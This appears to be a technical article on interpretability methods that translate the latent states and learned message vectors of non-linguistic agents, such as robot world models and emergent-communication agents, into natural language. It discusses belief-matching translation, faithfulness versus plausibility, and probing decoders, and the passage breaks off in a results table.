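# Translating the Latent States of Non-Linguistic Agents into Natural Language

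## What an agent's latent state is, and what it means to describe it

Translating the latent states of non-linguistic agents means describing in ordinary sentences the information in an artificial agent's internal vectors. Such an agent might be a robot controller or game-playing program that takes in images, predicts the results of possible actions and chooses one, all without reading or writing any words. Its *latent state* is the vector or set of vectors (lists of numbers) that encodes what it has perceived, remembered or predicted. These vectors are shaped by training, not designed to be readable, so printing the numbers won't explain why a robot knocked over a glass. A *translator* is any model that takes a latent state, or a message that one agent sends another in the same kind of code, and returns natural-language text.

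A language model will produce a fluent sentence about almost any input. It is much harder to find out whether that sentence reflects the content of the agent's latent vector, and whether that content affected what the agent did.

### A robot arm picks up a mug

Suppose a robot arm has a gripper and one camera, and a mug sits on the table in front of it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar system built at Meta. A Franka arm, a common laboratory model, had to grasp a cup using a single low-resolution camera, in laboratories that had supplied none of the system's training data.

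An *encoder* turns the observation $x$ into the latent state $z$. In V-JEPA 2, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. That is about 360,000 numbers, more than the image itself contained. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use only 192 numbers per image. A single frame is often not enough, since a box may now hide a mug that was in view a second ago. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent infer its latent state from the whole history of observations and actions.

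A *dynamics model* predicts the next latent from the current one and an action, $\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$. For the arm, an action is seven numbers: how far the gripper moves along three axes, how far it turns about three, and how far it opens or closes. Assran and colleagues trained the dynamics model on under 62 hours of robot video to reduce the difference between the predicted latent and the one the encoder computed from the actual next frame. A *world model* is a learned model, like this one, that predicts how the latent state or the observations change when the agent acts. Feeding its prediction back in with a second action, then a third, produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states for a candidate sequence of actions.

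Something then has to choose among the candidates. The V-JEPA 2 arm uses a *planner*. The experimenters supply a photograph of the finished grasp, the encoder turns it into a goal latent $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to it (the arm's own position readings also enter, but the formula leaves them out):

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert P(a_{1:T}; z_t) - z_g \rVert_1$$

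The planner searches by sampling 800 candidates, keeping the best and sampling again near those. After ten rounds, which take about sixteen seconds in total, the arm carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from a new image. The arm grasped the cup in 65% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, an earlier robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations. The goal is also given as an image, and Assran and colleagues leave goals stated in language to future work.

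Other agents have a *policy*, a network that maps the latent state straight to an action. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, present the third version of Dreamer, an agent that collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Its policy learns from imagined rollouts sixteen steps long, but when the agent acts, it samples from the policy with no lookahead. For the arm with a planner, describing the imagined future can help explain an action, because the rollout helped produce it. Dreamer uses rollouts only to train its policy, so a rollout generated at the moment of action would play no part in the choice. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train one model that can act either way, so one would need to know which mode was running before explaining an action by a rollout.

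### Latents with a picture and latents without one

Dreamer also has a *decoder* that rebuilds the camera image from the latent state. The decoder is trained together with the encoder, and Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depends mainly on learning from the reconstruction error and much less on learning from the reward signal. The latent state keeps a lot of visible detail because the decoder needs it to rebuild the image. In *CausalDreamer* (2026), a model that follows the recipe of the newer Dreamer 4 encodes a 224 × 224 frame as 64 vectors of 64 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from those 4,096 numbers alone.

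In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which introduced Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) decode imagined sequences into video that people can watch. After training on robot video, the model generates scenes in which an arm picks up objects or flips over a bowl, following commands that a human operator gives in real time. The decoded video is easy to turn into text, because a vision-language model can caption it.

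A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as V-JEPA 2 or LeWorldModel, is trained to predict latents rather than pixels. Its imagined rollouts are therefore sequences of vectors, with no images to caption. The training loss includes the distance between the predicted and encoded latents, $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert$. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector would minimize this distance, so JEPAs need a way to prevent such collapse. Maes and colleagues add a term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Because a JEPA does not have to reconstruct pixels, its encoder can discard unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

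A decoder can also be fitted after training. Maes and colleagues did this for a world model trained without reconstruction, and their decoder recovered the general scene from 192 numbers, but only some of the finer details, such as the angle of the gripper. Such a decoder translates the latent into pixels instead of words, and it has to draw the gripper at some angle even if the latent doesn't encode one. A model's family name is only a rough guide to whether it was trained to reconstruct images, since *MuDreamer* (2024) is a Dreamer that learns without doing so. To find out, one has to look at the training loss.

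### Where a translator gets its words

Every method of translation has the general form

$$\text{text} = T(z)$$

The text depends on the trained model $T$ as well as on the latent, although the notation suggests that it depends only on the latent. Some of the words come from the latent. If someone moves the mug and the text changes from "left of the gripper" to "right of the gripper", then $z$ carried the difference. Others come from $T$'s training labels. If no training caption mentioned a handle, $T$ will not mention one, whatever $z$ holds. The rest come from what $T$ had already learned about typical scenes. A large language model, for instance, has learned that mugs stand on tables and hold coffee, and that people pick them up by the handle.

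This last piece of knowledge does not hold for the robot. Assran and colleagues report that their gripper mostly takes the cup by the rim, with one finger inside. A language model would assign a high probability to the sentence "The arm is reaching for the handle", and most readers would accept it, but it would usually be false.

Bayes' rule shows how the sources mix. A translator that has learned to give likely text for a latent approximates

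$$p(\text{text} \mid z) \propto p(z \mid \text{text}) \, p(\text{text})$$

The factor $p(z \mid \text{text})$ is the latent's contribution, and $p(\text{text})$ is the probability $T$ assigns to the text before it receives a latent, based on its labels and earlier training. If $z$ does not encode how the gripper will take the mug, $p(z \mid \text{text})$ is the same for "by the handle" and "by the rim". Then $p(\text{text})$ alone determines which phrase $T$ writes, though the sentence reads as confidently as any other.

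### True of the world, true of the latent, relied on by the agent

A sentence about the mug is true if it matches the world. It is *faithful to the latent* if it states what the latent state encodes, whether or not the encoding is correct. The agent *relies* on a piece of content if changing that content in its latent state changes what the agent does.

Faithfulness to the latent needs a little care, because a vector contains no sentences to compare with. A workable reading is that $z$ encodes "the mug is full" if it lies where the encoder usually puts full mugs and not where it puts empty ones. On this reading a latent can be mistaken, and the answers to the three questions can come apart, as in these invented cases:

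| Description | True of the world | True of the latent | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug is ten centimetres from the gripper." | no | yes | yes |
| "The mug is full." | no | yes | no |
| "The handle points left." | yes | yes | no |
| "The mug is ceramic." | yes | no | no |

Suppose a translator describes a robot arm's latent state as "a full ceramic mug ten centimetres away, with its handle pointing left." The mug is really fourteen centimetres away, but the arm's one camera gives poor depth, so the latent encodes ten and the gripper closes on air. The ten-centimetre figure is false, yet an engineer needs it to find the fault, and a translator that "corrected" it to fourteen would hide the fault. The mug is also empty, with a dark glaze inside, though the arm would choose the same grip if it were full. The handle does point left, and the encoder registers it, but the gripper reaches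 for the rim whichever way the handle faces. The latent doesn't encode the material at all, and the translator guessed correctly because most mugs are ceramic.

The ceramic sentence is a *plausible gloss*, a description that fits the situation and convinces a reader but either does not come from the latent or describes something that played no part in the action. The sentence about the handle reads the latent correctly, but it would also be a plausible gloss if it were offered as the reason for the grip. An agent can rely only on content that its latent holds, but the latent can also hold content that the agent never uses, so finding content there does not show that the agent relies on it. To show reliance, experimenters have to alter the latent and observe the behaviour.

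In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a closely related distinction for language processing. They define the *plausibility* of an explanation as how convincing it is to humans, and its *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One of their examples closely resembles $T$. In it, a separate generator learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. They argue that this approach favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Because their definition of faithfulness concerns the reasoning behind a decision, an explanation must both read the latent correctly and report information the model relies on. For robots, it is useful to treat these requirements separately, because a translator can read the latent perfectly and still report information that doesn't affect the arm's behavior.

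Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human raters cannot judge faithfulness, because a rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Raters measure plausibility instead. An answer key cannot judge faithfulness either, because it records what the model should have registered. The sentence about ten centimetres counts as an error when scored against the mug's true position. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

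Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, so the "yes" and "no" in the table above are simplifications. No sentence captures 360,000 numbers, so it is more useful to ask how much of what the sentence states is present in them. Nobody has a settled way to measure this, even for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only test it through proxies, and the results vary across tasks and models.

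### Why the latent need not divide the world as words do

"The handle points left" may not be the kind of thing a latent can hold, although we have assumed so far that it is. Training rewarded the arm's world model for predicting well, not for representing the concepts of mug, handle and left separately.

The individual numbers in the vector are the least likely to match words. In LeWorldModel, the loss consists of the prediction error and a term that spreads the latents equally in all directions. Applying the same rotation to every latent, and rotating the predictor to match, leaves the loss unchanged on average. Training therefore doesn't favor one set of axes over another, so any given one of the 192 numbers need not stand for anything. In V-JEPA 2, each vector at least has a known location, but it corresponds to a patch of the image rather than an object, so a mug that covers several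 patches is spread over several vectors.

Larger patterns in the latent can also fail to match the distinctions we make in words. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes a latent state as a compression made for a purpose, and points out that prediction and control need different information. Two states with similar meanings may require different actions, and two that look different may be equivalent for control. For example, a mug just within the gripper's reach and a mug one centimetre beyond it are both "a mug in front of the arm", but the arm has to treat them differently. We would describe a red mug and a blue mug differently, though the arm can grip them the same way.

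Maes and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They measured their model's surprise, the gap between its predicted and actual next latent, when an object in a simulated scene suddenly jumped to another place or changed colour. Jumps raised surprise significantly in all three test environments. Colour changes raised it less, and not significantly. A person who writes "the red block" is therefore identifying the block by a feature whose changes had little effect on the model's surprise. However, the scenes were simple, and the result does not show that colour is missing from the latent.

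A latent state can also contain information that a linear model only partly recovers. In a task where the agent pushes a block, Maes and colleagues trained small models to predict physical quantities from the latent state. A linear model recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 but its angle with only 0.90. A small neural network reached 0.99 for both, so the latent state did contain the angle, but not in a fully linear way.

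Some designers build latents that are closer to nouns, with one component for each object. Kim finds this most useful in manipulation and warns that the split can fail with clutter, soft objects and fluids, which would include the coffee in the mug. A latent that doesn't match any vocabulary can still be used to answer many questions in language. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder, which had learned from images and video without any language, to a language model, and the pair scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. The score alone doesn't show how many of those questions the language model could have answered from its knowledge of ordinary scenes. The connection between vectors and words had to be learned from examples, and the work didn't produce a dictionary for translating one into the other.

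## Translating messages between agents by the beliefs they convey

Agents that cooperate on a task can learn to send each other vectors, called *message vectors*. For example, two simulated cars that cannot see one another learn to exchange lists of 64 numbers that help them reach their goals without colliding. No engineer decides what the numbers stand for. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) calls such a code "neuralese" and translates it into short English phrases.

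Machine translation between human languages usually learns from parallel text, such as the same speech in French and English. Neuralese has no bilingual speakers to write such text. Pairing the messages that an agent and a person send in the same situation may not produce accurate translations, because the two may be communicating different things. A car might transmit its exact coordinates at every step, while a human driver would only announce that she is entering the intersection. Andreas and colleagues therefore treat a message vector and a phrase as equivalent if they give a listener the same belief about the speaker's state.

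### The belief and the criterion

Call the speaker's observation $x_a$ and the listener's $x_b$. The speaker sends message $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x_a)$. A listener who knows these probabilities can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The belief $\beta$ assigns a probability to every state the speaker might be in. To compute it, we need to know how often a speaker sends $z$ in each state, whether $z$ is a phrase or a list of numbers. $\beta$ is what an ideal listener could infer from the message, but a real listening agent may ignore some of that information.

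The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one belief lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_{s} \beta_s \ln \frac{\beta_s}{\beta'_s}$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta'_s$ are the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the speaker being in state $s$.

Two messages can agree in one context and differ in another, so the translation criterion $q$ averages the divergence over contexts:

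$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z' \right]$$

Situations in which both $z$ and $z'$ are likely count most. To translate a robot's message $z_r$, one picks the human phrase $z_h$ with the smallest $q(z_r, z_h)$.

Conventional machine translation would instead pick the phrase with the highest $p(z_h \mid z_r)$, the one people use most often in the situations where the agent sends $z_r$. But people use some phrases in nearly every situation. In the slides for their talk, Andreas and colleagues give the example of an equation from advanced mathematics. Most people would answer "not sure" if asked whether it holds, so this method would translate an agent's confident "yes" as "not sure".

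### A message about four positions

The two rules can give different results, as an invented example shows. A car is equally likely to be in any of four positions, with A and B on the left and C and D on the right. The listener sees only the message.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent sends $z$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that a person says "hi" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
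| Probability that a person says "left side" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Belief after $z$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Belief after "hi" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Belief after "left side" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each belief is the corresponding row of probabilities divided by its sum. For $z$ the sum is 2.0, so position A gets 0.9/2.0 = 0.45.

The conventional rule translates $z$ as what a person would most likely say when the agent sends it. "Hi" has probability 0.6, because people say it 60% of the time wherever they are, while "left side" has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.082. The rule therefore translates $z$ as "hi", which gives the reader no information about where the car is.

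Under the belief rule, "left side" has a divergence of exactly zero from $z$. For "hi" the divergence is

$$2 \times 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) So the rule chooses "left side". People say that phrase a tenth as often as the agent sends $z$, but that factor cancels when the row is divided by its sum.

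### Computing it by sampling

With four positions the sums are easy. In the driving game they run over every combination of the two cars' observations, which is too many, so Andreas and colleagues estimate $q$ from samples:

1. Draw a pair of observations $(x_a, x_b)$ from the game.
2. Draw several alternative speaker states $x_a'$ that are compatible with the listener's observation $x_b$.
3. For the true state and each alternative, compute the probability that the agent would send the message vector and the probability that a person would use the candidate phrase.
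4. Scale each set of probabilities to sum to one, which gives two small beliefs, and take the KL divergence between them.
5. Average over many draws, giving more weight to those where both message and phrase are likely, and keep the phrase with the lowest average.

The third step needs a model of human speakers and a model of the agent. The human model is a small network that maps an observation to a probability for each phrase, and Andreas and colleagues fitted it to transcripts of people playing the game. The agent model predicts a message from the agent's current observation alone, although the agent's real messages also depend on its memory. If a car's message depends on what the other car sent two steps earlier, the model treats that dependence as random variation. The translation therefore covers what the message conveys about the speaker's present observation, and it reflects a plan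 held in memory only as far as the plan correlates with that observation.

The designer also has to know which states are possible and how likely each one is. This is simple in the driving game, where a state is a position, an orientation, a goal and a map. For the robot arm with its camera and mug, someone would have to supply a distribution over whole scenes and people's messages about those scenes.

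### Why beliefs and not actions

Two messages could instead count as equivalent when they make a listener *do* the same thing. Andreas and colleagues call this the pragmatic view of meaning and their own view the semantic one. They illustrate the difference with an example about shapes.

One language names each of three shapes, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker has to tell a listener which shape is the target, and the listener then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The target is a large hexagon. "Many" covers the hexagon and a small shape, while "few" covers only the third shape, which is large.

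If the aim is for the listener to act correctly, "hexagon" translates to "few", because only that word guarantees that the listener will pull the "large" lever. But it also gives the listener a false idea of the target. If the listener should instead form the right belief, "hexagon" translates to "many", which is true of the hexagon but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull.

Andreas and colleagues choose "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about what a learned system represents, as well as to work with it. This seems the right choice for describing a latent state. A translator trained only on whether its readers act well can be rewarded for printing "few". The pragmatic rule is still useful in a joint task where nobody needs to understand the partner, and translating by beliefs gives up some reward there.

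### How much reward a translation can cost

How much reward is at stake depends on how closely the beliefs match. Andreas and colleagues show that if $q(z_r, z_h) \le D$ for the translations, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{translated}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{original}}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. The KL divergence is at least $2\delta^2$ (Pinsker's inequality). Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average (Jensen's inequality), the average $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

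A listener who understands the original message picks the best action under belief $\beta$, while a listener who hears the translation picks the best action under the translated belief $\beta'$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing $\beta$ with $\beta'$ changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most $\delta$. Under $\beta'$, the original action therefore earns within $\delta$ of its old value, and the second listener's action earns at least as much as the original action. The second listener's real expected reward, computed under $\beta$, is lower than this by at most another $\delta$. The total loss is at most $2\delta$, and its average is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

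The proof assumes a game with one message and one action, and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the two observations and the action. It also assumes that the listener draws the correct belief from a message in their own language and then acts on it perfectly. The proof has a small gap because the criterion $q$ averages over contexts where both the message and its translation are likely, while the reward averages over the contexts that players actually meet, and the proof treats the two averages as equal. They are equal in the four-position example because the listener has no context.

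The guarantee is only useful for very close translations. Translating $z$ as "hi" gives $D \approx 0.37$, and the bound then allows a loss of 0.86 out of 1. A listener who had to guess left or right would actually lose 0.4, falling from 90% correct to 50%. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only when $D$ is at most 0.005 nats.

People can play in different ways. For example, some drivers give their position on the map and others give it relative to something else. The paper also shows that if each group has its own phrases, and one group's phrases convey exactly the same beliefs as the agent's messages, the criterion finds those phrases however rare the group is. The conventional rule would favour the larger group.

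### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on three games. In two of them, the speaker has to pick out one of a pair, which is two colours in one game and two photographs of birds in the other. The third is the driving game. They paid online workers to play it in pairs, using messages of one to three words, and told them they were driving in thick fog. This produced 382 games on five road layouts.

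In the main test, which measures belief, a listener receives a translated message and two possible speaker states and guesses which state produced the message, so chance accuracy is 0.50. The listener is a "model human", a simple regression that ignores word order and scores how well a set of words fits a state. The table combines the colour and bird results in *Translating Neuralese* with those for driving.

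| Game | Agent to agent, untranslated | Person to model human, untranslated | Agent to model human, direct translation | Agent to model human, belief translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

In the colour game, the model human did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's own words. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a better strategy than people use, and that translation preserved it. In the bird game, the model human did almost as well with translated neuralese as with human speakers' words. In the driving game, however, it identified the right state only 57% of the time with belief translation, seven points above chance, and did worse than chance with direct translation. The agents identified the right state 85% of the time from the same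 kind of message, so most of what the vectors conveyed about the cars' states didn't reach the model human.

The belief method also scored highest when translating from English to neuralese, with 0.73 for colours, 0.60 for birds and 0.61 for driving. Direct translation scored 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45.

Andreas and colleagues also tested behaviour in the driving game. Players earned an average reward of 1.54 with belief translation, compared with 1.49 for direct translation, 1.35 for phrases chosen at random and 1.93 for two agents using neuralese. They completed 67% of games with either belief or direct translation. The evaluation replayed a real person's recorded moves and messages and discarded whatever the agent sent back, so the reward tests translation from English into neuralese rather than the reverse. The gap between 1.54 and 1.49 is also small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

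The model human matched the judgments of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. These figures are the same as its accuracy on people's untranslated messages, so they seem to come from one measurement. They show that it can usually interpret phrases that people chose, but no person in these tests read a phrase that the translator chose. The translator may pick odd phrases. For one colour, its five best candidates were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown".

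### A fixed list of phrases

The translator can only return phrases from a list. For colours, the list held every word that appeared at least five times in the naming data. For birds, it held the 50 most frequent two-word phrases, and for driving, it held every message that the players had sent more than three times.

The translator also always returns a phrase, even when nothing on its list fits. Suppose the agent in the four-position example has another message, which it sends equally often in A and C and never in B or D. In English this would be "A or C", but the list holds only "hi" and "left side". The divergence is about 1.20 nats for "left side" and 0.69 for "hi", so the translator prints "hi" and loses 0.69 nats, which is all the information the message carried. A reader who sees only the word would take the message for a greeting, though the score would show that the match was poor.

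The best phrases for one message about birds were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agent appears to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. They may be right, but the 50 frequent phrases available as translations probably describe little else, so an agent that used a finer texture of the plumage would also receive the nearest phrase about size or colour.

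More recent work looks for structure inside messages instead of matching whole messages. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) presents an algorithm that pairs pieces of agents' messages with pieces of meaning. The algorithm finds some pieces that have several meanings and some that share a meaning with other pieces. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) extracts rules that link messages to content, and notes that researchers have not yet studied how to interpret such messages extensively. A translator with an inventory of pieces might be able to build "A or C" from smaller ones, if the agents' code has them.

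### Symbols that name nothing

Before *Translating Neuralese*, researchers mostly grouped the situations in which agents sent similar messages and then named the groups by hand. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used a game with two photographs. The sender knows which one is the target and sends the receiver a single, initially meaningless symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picks the target.

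The agents succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games. One type of sender used two symbols, which roughly divided living from non-living things. Another used up to 58. When Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them, 46% of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons, which was 27 percentage points above chance.

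Lazaridou and colleagues changed the sender's training so that people could read its symbols. The sender alternated between playing the game and labelling photographs with 100 ordinary nouns, which attached a noun to each symbol. When the target belonged to one of the labelled classes, the sender used the right noun 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. They also had the agents play with a different set of images, most of which didn't clearly show any of the 100 objects, and asked people to guess the target from the sender's noun. People guessed correctly in 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For example, all ten people matched "dolphin" to a picture of a stretch of sea.

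Lazaridou and colleagues thought their results suggested that the symbols stood for general concepts rather than low-level visual properties. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the games without the labelling task and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared which images each agent represented as similar. After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other, but at only 0.33 with those of the input image features. Two avocados that looked alike had moved far apart in the sender's representation space, and a cabin in a field had moved close to a telephone.

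Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the agents pairs of random noise vectors in place of image features. Agents trained on photographs still succeeded 95% of the time. In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver get different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should force them to communicate about the kind. Agents trained on that version succeeded on noise 87% of the time. When the researchers swapped which noise vector was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. A symbol seems to encode how the target differs from the other image on some low-level property, which requires no concept. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls this unsurprising, since agents can win such games by computing a kind of hash code from the image, perhaps even from its pixels.

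The agents' success on noise shows that they can manage without conceptual information, though they may still use it when they have photographs. A symbol that often accompanies beavers therefore need not mean "beaver", and translating it that way would be a plausible gloss, like calling the robot's mug ceramic.

Belief matching only partly avoids this problem. The belief depends on the listener's context, so in principle it can capture a message that compares two images. However, $q$ is averaged over states that the game produces. If a low-level property of bird photographs happens to correlate with black wings, then "black wings" and the agent's message pick out the same bird in nearly every sampled pair, and $q$ is close to zero. Testing on unusual states, such as images of noise, would distinguish the two, because the message would still work but the phrase would have nothing to refer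 to.

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) compares a human message with a network's encoding by checking which objects each would pick out in many other situations from the same dataset. The message and the encoding agreed on nearly 90% of decisions about individual objects. This is better evidence of shared meaning than agreement in the original situation, where any two speakers who always identify the target will agree whatever their messages mean. However, all the comparison situations came from the data that the game was built on.

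### Translating without shared states

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) translates messages without the table of states. A sender describes a photograph in six symbols, each from a set of 64, and a receiver has to find that photograph among ten. The training data are the agents' messages and English captions for the same kind of photographs, not matched to each other. A language model learns English, then the agents' code, and then learns to translate by back-translation, in which it turns a message into English and trains on recovering the original message from the English.

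Levy and colleagues present this as the first attempt to translate such a code without parallel data, and count *Translating Neuralese* among the methods that needed pairs of messages and phrases. Andreas and colleagues describe their method in *Translating Neuralese* as working without parallel data. The two groups disagree mostly about what "parallel data" means. *Translating Neuralese* uses no pairs known to have the same meaning, but it needs agents and people to play the same game in states that the translator can compare, while Levy and colleagues need only the two files.

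Their translations are fluent and often name the main object. The best score on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences, was 9.2. The same system scored 5.7 when translating Chinese captions into English, and about 0.07 on messages from untrained agents. Another measure uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well the text fits the photograph. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages. That is less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of real captions.

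Both measures reward a translation for resembling a caption of the photograph, whether or not it matches the message. One translation correctly described part of the scene but added "and a mouse" when there was none. Levy and colleagues attribute such additions to the narrow range of caption lengths in training. In one version of their game, all ten photographs contain the same kind of object, so the sender of a giraffe picture cannot help the receiver by communicating "giraffe". Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents in this version use low-level features such as angle, background and object size. A translation that names the giraffe still scores well, however, and the translations from this version had the second-highest BLEU score of the four versions, 7.4.

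Levy and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on the same game from different random starting points. How well the system translated one pair's message about an image was almost uncorrelated with how well it translated another pair's message about the same image. They take this as a sign that each pair develops its own code, so a dictionary for one pair would not help translate another's messages.

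### Keeping messages close to language from the start

The other option is to keep the codes from drifting so far from human language. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general approach as adding a supervised objective to the reward, so that agents learn to do the task and send meaningful messages at the same time. Lazaridou and colleagues' labelling task was an early example of this approach.

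*Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) aligns the agents' message space with vectors that represent human sentences, so one can read a message by looking up the sentences nearest to it. Li and colleagues report that the resulting codes also work with teammates the agents did not train with and in task states they had not encountered, an advantage over codes that only one pair can use. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* compresses messages into discrete symbols and aligns these with human concepts, using data from a large language model. It describes a three-way conflict between doing the task well, keeping messages short and making them readable.

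Because of that conflict, the nearest sentence may leave out part of a message. The reward encourages the agents to transmit whatever helps with the task, while the alignment objective only encourages them to stay near a suitable sentence. A vector can lie close to "the mug is on the left" and still encode the mug's exact distance in small deviations from that point, which a partner could learn to use. One can check for this with the belief criterion, by measuring the divergence between what a listener could infer from the vector and what the listener could infer from the sentence.

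## Training decoders on labelled environment states

Matching messages to phrases requires people who describe the same situations as the agent, and an agent that works alone has no human counterpart. If the agent acts in a simulator, a short program can turn the simulator's records of every object's position, kind and colour into text. A network can then learn to produce that text from the agent's latent state. This network is also called a decoder, although Dreamer's decoder outputs images instead of text.

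### The recipe

1. Run the agent in the simulator. At chosen moments, save its latent state $h_t$ together with the simulator's record of the true state.
2. Generate text from the record. A template such as "What colour is the chair?" gives a question $q$, and the record gives the answer $y$. For captions, the template produces a whole sentence and there is no question.
3. Protect the agent from the decoder. One can finish training the agent and freeze its weights, or train both side by side with a *stop-gradient*, a block that lets the decoder read $h_t$ but sends no corrections back to the agent.
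4. Train the decoder's weights $\phi$ to give the true answer a high probability.
5. Test the decoder on new episodes.

The training loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \log p_\phi\big(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, q,\, \mathrm{sg}(h_t)\big)\right]$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th word of the answer and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. A decoder that gives a correct one-word answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

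Without the third step, training on the decoder's errors would also change the agent, which would learn to store whatever the questions are about. The latent state might then encode colours only because the experimenter included questions about them.

### Questions about an L-shaped room

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to agents that explore a simulated L-shaped room. A program fills the room with 2 to 20 objects in 10 colours and 50 kinds (which the paper calls "shapes"), such as chairs, teddies and bathtubs. The agent receives a small first-person image at each of 900 steps, which take 30 seconds in total. It earns one point the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited every object, it can earn the points again. Its policy takes no words as input, and the reward doesn't depend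 on telling a chair from a teddy.

The agent's memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a hidden state $h_t$ at every step. Das and colleagues compared three agents. The plain LSTM agent learns only from the exploration reward. The other two also roll their state forward by up to 16 steps, given the actions taken, and learn from how well the result predicts a future image. SimCore predicts the image's pixels. CPC|A (action-conditional contrastive predictive coding) only has to distinguish an encoding of the true future image from encodings of images from other episodes.

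The decoder is a second LSTM. It starts from $h_t$, receives the question at each of 12 computation steps, and then assigns a probability to every one-word answer in its vocabulary. Das and colleagues scored its top answer at the end of the episode. The object the question is about may be out of view by then, and then the answer has to come from the agent's memory.

Two other agents served as comparisons. The "question-only" agent received blank images, so its decoder could only use regularities in the questions and answers. The other trained without the stop-gradient, so it learned to answer the questions as well as to explore. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

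| Question | Question only | Plain LSTM | CPC (contrastive) | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |
| What shape is the green object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
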